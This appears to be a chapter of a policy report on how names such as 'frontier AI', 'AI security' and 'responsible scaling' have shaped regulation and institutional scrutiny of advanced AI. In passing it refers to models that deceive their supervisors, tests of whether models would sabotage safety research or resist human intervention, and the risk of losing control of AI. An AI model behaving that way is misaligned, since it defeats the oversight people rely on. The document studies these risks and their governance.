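In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. When opinions are this widespread, a new name is less likely to prevent a stigma from forming, and politicians have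 a reason to support scrutiny whatever the technology is called.

The most serious harm people fear from AI has not happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Windscale had already burned and leaked when BNFL renamed it, so anyone could see that the hazard was real. Nobody can yet tell from accident records whether the hazard from AI is real, and the answer determines whether the first or second prediction applies.

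## "Frontier AI": naming a category of models

"Frontier AI" names a class of things that governments can make rules for, as does "brownfields", the American label for idle and possibly contaminated land. It did not replace a name that frightened people, as "MRI" and "Sellafield" did. For years the phrase was mild praise for new research. In 2023 a group of researchers gave it a definition that includes danger, and in 2025 California put it into law.

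### How the word came to suggest danger

In October 2023, as Britain prepared an international summit on AI safety, the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, searched databases of news and journal articles and found earlier uses, starting around 2018 and often in Chinese sources or in articles about China. "Frontier" then meant only cutting-edge, as it had in 1955, when an American military journal applied it to guided missiles.

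The newer meaning dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous abilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, hacking on a catastrophic scale and evading human control. A model qualified if it might have such abilities, because developers often cannot tell in advance what a new model will be able to do.

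Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI. Most of the others worked at universities and think tanks. They all wrote as individuals, but OpenAI also put the paper on its website, so Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase and partly right about the definition. The paper argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, and it discussed registration, penalties and licences. Large companies can afford a licence more easily than small rivals can, so the discussion of regulation doesn't show that the companies' employees were disinterested.

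Twenty days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as an "industry non-profit" that draws on its members' expertise. Its founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excludes every model already on the market, and it doesn't mention danger.

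The British government announced £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce" in April 2023. By September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its focus, and the announcement of the new name used almost the same definition as the July paper.

"Foundation model" describes how developers build a model, "general-purpose AI" describes the range of things it can do, and "frontier" describes how it compares with other models. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's draft AI Act already used it for a broader class. But people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI.

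"Frontier" can mean that a model is among the best or that it may be dangerous. The comparison with other models creates this ambiguity, which the other two terms avoid. The two properties are different because if last year's best model could help somebody make a weapon, it can still do so after five models have overtaken it.

### The case against the word

Helfrich (2024) argues in *The harms of terminology* that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because the metaphor is colonial, makes progress seem inevitable, and draws attention away from present harms.

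In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue that AI companies behave much like the settlers who colonized the American West. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner treated westward expansion as the key to American history. Historians in the 1980s answered that "the frontier" had been a polite excuse for settlers to take what they wanted. AI developers have trained models on copyrighted work without a settled legal right to do so, much as gold miners in the 1840s trespassed on public land and staked private claims there. OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyans little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, some of it describing murder and child abuse.

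These complaints are serious, but the word "frontier" probably had little to do with them. The Kenyans' work went into the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released months before the 2023 paper made "frontier AI" a common term. Companies could still use the metaphor to excuse such conduct afterwards.

One argument is that the word "frontier" makes AI development seem inevitable, because people expect a frontier to move. Once they accept the metaphor, they may ask who will get there first and forget to ask whether anyone should go. Sanders and Schneier fear a story about America's "inexorable struggle with China", and California's law describes smaller companies as "behind the frontier", as if every company were travelling the same way. But the word is compatible with restraint. In the paper that popularised it, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to avoid large jumps in ability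 between successive models and to withhold any model whose risks were too great.

The premise about attention has more support. Stilgoe complained that the risks on the summit's agenda were "mostly imaginary". Noel Sharkey, a British professor of AI and robotics, pointed to systems that police forces, employers and airports already used, which researchers had found to be inaccurate and biased against people of colour, women and disabled people. He said that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems". Britain's taskforce is some evidence for this, since the government renamed it specifically to reflect a narrower focus.

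American legislators have addressed both present harms and frontier risks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that Colorado, Illinois and California have rules on discrimination or automated decisions, and that California also has a frontier law. Nobody can say whether legislators would have done more about present harms if the term "frontier AI" had never caught on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends looking ahead, as long as people consider only futures they can reasonably understand from current knowledge. Hacking by AI has already become a present concern. In June 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to strengthen their cyber defences, partly because of what new models can do.

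Other critics dislike the word for different reasons. In *Safe frontier model is an oxymoron*, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology takes the 2023 definition literally. If frontier models are by definition potentially dangerous, he thinks people should treat them as unsafe by design, and companies cannot make them safe just by programming safety into them. Palladium's *Frontier Panic*, a July 2026 essay, calls the frontier model "a new object of fear and ambition". Some people therefore find the word too flattering to AI and others find it too alarming, an ambiguity Nerlich had noticed in 2023.

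The main reply to all of them is that regulators who want to deal with a few very powerful models need a way to refer to them, or their rules will also cover every company that uses a spam filter. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* makes this case. It finds "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that governance should not be limited to those models. This is a good argument for having a category, but a weaker one for the word "frontier", because the European Union has managed without it.

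### Four governments, several definitions

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law. They suggested starting with the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate beforehand.

California defined "frontier model" in SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Its developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A developer with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of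 catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The industry evidently disagreed about whether a "frontier" category would serve its interests.

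New York's RAISE Act had a broader definition when the governor signed it in December 2025. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered models distilled from these if their computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The state amended the act in March 2026, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition of covered models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for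 Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act instead refers to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". As passed in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers in Europe report to regulators, whereas California makes developers publish much of the information.

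President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), took a different approach. It directs officials to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence.

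A test of ability is better in principle than a count of operations because it measures something closer to the danger. But because the test is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA chose a sensible threshold or applied it fairly. The White House also said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covers.

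### One model under five tests

Suppose a large American company has a model that meets every threshold above, and distils it into a cheaper one. The new model has 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learns from 25 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token, gives the size of the training run:

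operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵

Suppose the computing costs $20 million. The company has made a new model instead of modifying the old one, so on a plain reading of California's law the old model's operations do not count.

| Rule | Test | Does it cover the distilled model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No, it has 30% of that |
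| RAISE Act, as first signed | As above plus $100 million of computing, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | No |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, unless the developer rebuts it |
| June 2026 US order | Classified test of hacking ability | Outsiders cannot tell |

The distilled model might be nearly as good at designing a pathogen as the large model it learned from, but California would still require a public report only on the large one.

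### Did the name change scrutiny?

Before SB 53, companies published safety frameworks voluntarily, but California's legislators found their reporting inconsistent and, for some developers, insufficient. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into something the state can monitor and enforce. A developer can now face a civil penalty for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The label "frontier AI" therefore came with legal duties that were new to California companies.

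It is less clear that the word helped create those duties. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models", using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Officials evidently did not need the word "frontier" to write demanding rules for these models, and the 2026 order used the word in undemanding ones.

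This fits the prediction that changing a definition affects official scrutiny more than changing a word does. New York's amendment is a particularly clear example because the state kept the word "frontier" but changed its definition. The law then no longer covered some distilled models, much as refined sugar had avoided the "bioengineered" label. So far, the evidence shows only what laws require. California's office will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, so it is too early to know how closely anyone is looking.

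There is also little sign that the name has reduced scrutiny. The secrecy in Washington comes from classification and the White House's refusal to publish, and would be just as complete under another name. Critics' complaints about the word are backlash, but legislators have adopted it anyway. Britain dropped "frontier" from its taskforce's name within months, when the body became the AI Safety Institute.

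As for warranted trust, the public can read what California's developers publish, but developers may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state can penalise companies for breaking the rules, but SB 53 does not require them to get permission before releasing a model. Under the federal scheme, Americans mostly have to rely on faith. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued in October that they should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

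### What falls outside the category

Any fixed number of operations will become a worse guide to the frontier over time. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will cross 10²⁶, while better methods will let developers build dangerous ones below it. The Institute for Law & AI cites a precedent from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and had to update the threshold six times within a decade. California anticipated this problem by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the definition. The legislature also acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and left those to later laws.

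For now, evaluation of such models is mostly voluntary for American developers. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests various models and works with some developers on deeper safety checks, but developers choose whether to take part.

Anderljung and colleagues excluded specialised models from "frontier AI", however dangerous, because they thought more targeted laws would suit these models better. They wanted governments to fill any gaps urgently. They mention a drug-discovery system that researchers deliberately set to look for poisons, which identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons.

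The systems that worried Sharkey, such as those that screen job applicants, are usually far too small to count as frontier models. Colorado and Illinois cover them under separate laws on automated decisions and discrimination. Those laws regulate how people use a system, so an employer who rejects applicants unfairly may be liable even though the model isn't a frontier model.

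## "AI security": renaming the safety institutes

In 2025, Britain and the United States each dropped "safety" from the name of the government body that tests frontier AI models. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. "MRI" and "Sellafield" were new names for things people feared, whereas these governments renamed the bodies that test the technology. A change in what those bodies look for could therefore reduce scrutiny even if the public never noticed the new names.

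### Safety, security and *ānquán*

"Safety" usually means preventing harm from any source, and "security" means protection against people who intend harm. An airline's safety engineers look for cracks in an engine, while airport security staff look for hijackers. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) pointed out that few languages make this distinction. Chinese uses *ānquán* for both, and German uses *Sicherheit*.

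The distinction works less well for AI than for aircraft. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is clearly a security problem, and a hiring system that accidentally marks down women clearly isn't, but a model that deceives its supervisors is harder to classify. No human attacker is involved, yet the supervisors have to defend themselves much as they would against a spy. At the extreme, people could lose control of AI systems. An institute for AI "security" could study this risk or ignore it without contradicting its name.

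### The British announcement

The British institute began with a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of three companies it now tests: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), they told him how fast AI was improving, and Sunak recalled that the pace was "surprising even to them". He launched the institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the institute would explore every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

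The UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early tests: abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The second area included "biased outputs" and "systemic discrimination". The paper also stated that both safety and security were in scope.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's scientists were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better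 reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

Kyle's statements are not quite consistent. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change" but also promised a "renewed focus". In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

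That last claim is wrong about the institute's plans, since the 2023 paper had included bias, but it is closer to the truth about what the staff had done. Looking back on its first year, the AI Safety Institute wrote that it had built tests for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and "impacts on society". Only the last is likely to have included much work on bias.

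### Narrower, broader or the same?

Most early objections were to the exclusion of bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" by it. He told The Independent that it was unclear whether anyone else in government had a plan to deal with harms from bias (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

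The Center for AI Policy was more worried about machines that go wrong by themselves. It thought the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about who is flying a plane while ignoring whether the plane is safe. Kyle had already answered this in his Munich speech, where he said that his scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

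Kyle had no such answer to Birtwistle, because he had announced the exclusion of bias himself. Leaving bias to another body has some merit, since whether a hiring system discriminates depends largely on how an employer uses it, and a laboratory that tests new models before release will see little of that. But this works only if another body does test for bias. The main programme Kyle named, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports developing ways to reduce bias, which is different from checking each new frontier model for it.

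Another defence is that the old name gave a false impression. According to the Center for AI Policy, some people had come to think that "AI safety" included protection from emotional harm, which is a highly partisan subject in the United States. If many people believed that the institute policed opinions, the new name corrected a misunderstanding, as "MRI" did. In his speech and letter, Kyle cited no survey showing that many people believed this.

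The new name has not been clear to everyone either. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presented the change as a move towards computer security, although Kyle's list also included biological weapons and fraud. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) described the name as reflecting a broader mandate that covered both safety and security, but the 2023 paper had already included both.

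A third defence is that the old name had become a political liability. Days before Kyle spoke, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios. Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. An institute with "safety" in its name was easy to attack that month, and it relied on the goodwill of American companies. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, did not mind the change. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in a statement published in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. Ministers never gave American pressure as a reason, so this motive is a guess based on the timing, as it was with Sellafield.

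### What the British institute has done since

The next table compares the 2023 plan with the institute's later work, mostly as listed on the website of the AI Security Institute.

| Subject | Plan in November 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Test whether models help attackers | Tests of hacking by GPT-5.5 and other models, and a criminal misuse team |
| Safeguards | Test how easily attackers can break them | Continued, partly in collaboration with Microsoft |
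| Loss of control | Test for deception, self-copying and resistance to human intervention | A research plan in March 2025, and tests in April 2026 of whether models would sabotage safety research |
| Manipulation and psychological effects | Study as part of effects on society | A large study of persuasion in *Science*, and a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear |
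| Bias and discrimination | Study as part of effects on society | Excluded by the minister |

The institute continued to work on loss of control. Less than a month after the renaming, it published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. Its first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each, and one of the fund's aims was to "ensure oversight and control" of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

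In November 2026 the institute's directors raised the same risk with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), part of which he read to a parliamentary committee. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Some critics had expected the institute to concentrate on criminals instead.

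The record on social harms is mixed. The institute kept working on persuasion and sycophancy, which can cause harm without a malicious attacker. In April 2025 it also announced 20 grants for "systemic safety", keeping the word "safety" in the name. Bias is the only subject from the original plan that ministers openly removed.

A list of publications is only a rough measure of an institute's work. It shows that staff still study loss of control, but not whether the renaming changed how much time they spend on it.

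Funding is another rough measure. The government started the institute's predecessor with £100 million in 2023. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. It listed this under "AI Security", as part of a total of £415 million that also included £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre to find software vulnerabilities. The word "security" may have helped the institute get a share. But AI's hacking abilities had also grown a great deal since 2025, and a chancellor would have had reason to spend more whatever the institute was called.

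In 2026 Burnham moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of the whole government, as part of a reorganisation set out in the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The institute's mission has also changed, though neither version contains the word "safety" or "security". It was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" (the UK government's *AI Safety Institute*) and is now to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" (the UK government's *AI Security Institute*).

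### Testing by permission

The institute has never had the power to make a company hand over a model. The 2023 paper said the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. Kyle said in Munich that its tests were not "a barrier to market access". Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and in 2026 oliritchie was still calling for such rules in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

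For a while, voluntary access worked fairly well. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. On the day Kyle announced the new name, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would continue to work closely with the institute, and Anthropic signed an agreement with the British government to explore how AI could improve public services. The government was therefore becoming a partner of a company whose models it tested.

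In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. With that model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month Anthropic withheld a second model, and OpenAI was reportedly going to withhold one too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

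The White House had asked for this. It wanted American officials to review the new models before the British did, "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its pre-release access to models (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

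This episode weakens the political case for the new name. If Britain dropped "safety" partly to stay on good terms with Washington, the change did not stop the White House from interrupting the institute's tests nineteen months later. Nobody can know whether an institute that kept the old name would have lost access sooner. A legal right to test models sold in Britain would have protected the institute better than either name, although American companies could still have delayed selling their models there.

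### The American change

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the American change on 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd complaint about the old institute, because it was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards and does not regulate AI companies.

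Members of Congress wanted to drop the word "safety" before Lutnick did. In 2024 a House committee approved a bipartisan bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". That name would at least have kept the idea that a system should work properly, whereas "Standards and Innovation" contains no reference to any kind of harm.

Lutnick changed the institute's tasks as well as its name. The old institute had mainly studied the risks of AI and advised on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce told the new centre to keep testing models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to compare American and foreign AI systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries'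 systems, help ensure American "dominance" of international standards, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks. An official can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by having it find some. Demonstrating that people will lose control of a future model is much harder, although laboratory tests for deception provide some evidence. The phrase "such as" leaves the centre free to run those tests, but its instructions do not mention loss of control. They cover covert behaviour specifically in adversaries' systems, even though an American model could deceive its developers just as easily.

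The task of opposing foreign regulation is a bigger departure, because the centre must both test American companies' products and defend those companies against other governments' rules. If it found a serious danger in an American model, that finding could become the best argument for the foreign regulation the centre is supposed to oppose.

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in MacKenzie's statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), a critic, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all" in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*. The list of tasks supports Carvao on priorities, but it also shows that tests for the most obvious dangers were meant to continue. The centre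 still tests models whose developers agree.

Lutnick's statement is about intentions, so it is weaker evidence than the British institute's list of publications. A fair comparison would need the centre's budget, staff and completed tests for several years before and after June 2025. Even that would miss some American scrutiny, such as the classified tests under the executive order of June 2026. In September 2026 President Trump also renamed the centre's subject, ordering agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", although some still write "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

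### The word disappears from international names

The Bletchley Park meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is accurate but hard to remember. The following April, a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), referred to the next meeting of "AI Security Institutes".

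So many bodies dropped "safety" from their names in about a year that it is difficult to tell what effect any one new name had. The same change in political mood could have led to both the new names and the new priorities.

### A change of word or of scope?

Britain mostly just changed its institute's name, though it also dropped bias from the institute's scope and added a team on criminal misuse. The United States rewrote its institute's tasks as well as changing the name. This fits the fourth prediction, that changing a definition affects official scrutiny more than changing a word. British staff kept studying loss of control, which the new name might have excluded. Bias left the programme because a minister excluded it, which he could have done without changing the name. But two institutes are a small sample, and the governments that chose the names also chose the priorities.

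The new name itself caused some backlash, with a few critics objecting to the loss of the word "safety". Neither government reversed its decision.

The sixth prediction is that public trust will match safety more closely where an independent body can inspect, refuse permission and publish. Neither institute can refuse permission, and both can inspect only what companies show them. The British institute publishes a fair amount, but Kyle said of its tests of models from around the world that "we can't discuss these results publicly". MPs have also had some trouble examining the institute. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons business committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*), and the date it then offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

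No wording experiment seems to have compared "AI safety" with "AI security", so Kyle's claim about public expectations remains untested. An inexpensive survey could test it by asking people what they think an institute with each name does and how much they would trust its verdict on a new model.

Finding out what was missed by excluding bias would take more work. Somebody outside government could take the tests for biased outputs planned in the 2023 paper, run them on the models the institute has examined since, and see whether they reveal problems that no other public body had found.

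## "Responsible scaling": a name that makes a promise

The British and American institutes can test only the models that developers agree to show them, so much of the restraint on frontier AI still comes from rules that developers write for themselves. Anthropic calls its rules a Responsible Scaling Policy. "Scaling" here means making AI models more capable, and "responsible" is the company's own judgement of how it does so. That makes the name evaluative, like BP's "beyond petroleum". Unlike BP's slogan, though, Anthropic's policy originally came with conditions under which the company would have to stop scaling.

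### How the policy was supposed to work

The fullest early explanation of responsible scaling is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under such a policy, a developer decides which abilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards and regularly tests its models for early signs of them. If a model develops one of these abilities, the developer must either have stronger safeguards ready or pause. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that developers were following their policies.

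Suppose tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer then needs restrictions that reliably stop users from getting this help, and security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Without the restrictions, the developer should not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. Without the security, it should protect the weights as well as it can and stop developing models with such abilities until its security improves.

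Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation appeared, but it did not come up with the idea alone. METR had been consulting several parties about the idea and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of it. The British government promoted a version called "responsible capability scaling".

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above for later. It committed the company to "pause the scaling" or delay new models if it could not meet the requirements of the relevant level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy, which it described as something "we are unilaterally adopting".

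OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a "Preparedness Framework", and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with a "Frontier Safety Framework". Neither name mentions scaling. "Preparedness" is also a promise, since a company can turn out to be unprepared, while "Frontier Safety" mostly describes the document's subject. Anthropic considers both frameworks broadly similar to its own.

### "Catastrophic scaling"

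Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, attacked the name within weeks. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he called "responsible scaling" misleading and suggested that "catastrophic scaling" might be more apt if developers could not rule out a 1% risk of human extinction, which he thought was the case for models at ASL-3. He wanted to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and have each one begin by explaining that it was voluntary. His summary (simeon_c, 2023) said the framework lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and allowed "overselling while underdelivering".

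The 1% was his own judgement, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. A company that calls its risk-taking responsible ought to be able to say how much risk it is taking. In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS, which compared Anthropic's policy with the British guidance, also called for risk thresholds that others could verify.

The word "scaling" caused a separate problem. A policy on how to scale implies that the developer will keep scaling, at least until a test result requires it to stop. Some of METR's readers worried that people would see conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate worldwide pause. On 26 October METR edited its explanation to clarify that it was not claiming this, and that voluntary policies could not replace regulation.

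Supporters answered that the policies made a pause more likely. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, while responsible scaling policies were a concrete and necessary first step. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, because it made safeguards urgent and made a pause more likely if the company could not get them ready in time. He agreed that regulation was still necessary.

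Both men had an interest in the idea's success, but their argument was reasonable. It defended the policy, though, and they could have accepted Campos's new name without giving up any of it. The argument also relied heavily on the commitment to pause.

### Three revisions that kept the pledge

Anthropic revised the policy three times before 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records what it changed:

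- In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter one had forced staff to test often instead of well.
- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had built models that needed the level below.
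- In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing a model. It reasoned that few employees could do this, and that attackers were more likely to trick a model into misbehaving than to steal it.

Each change had a plausible reason, but together they gave Anthropic more discretion. Anthropic made the last change in the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, narrowing the standard just as the company had to meet it.

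The policy also had real effects. To comply with ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It applied the stricter safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the central pledge, describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

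### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic says the old policy required it to keep the risk from its models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

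Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The table compares the two policies when Anthropic has such a model but its safeguards are not ready.

| Situation | Policy of 2023 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival | Pause or delay | Delay until the safeguards are ready or the lead is gone |
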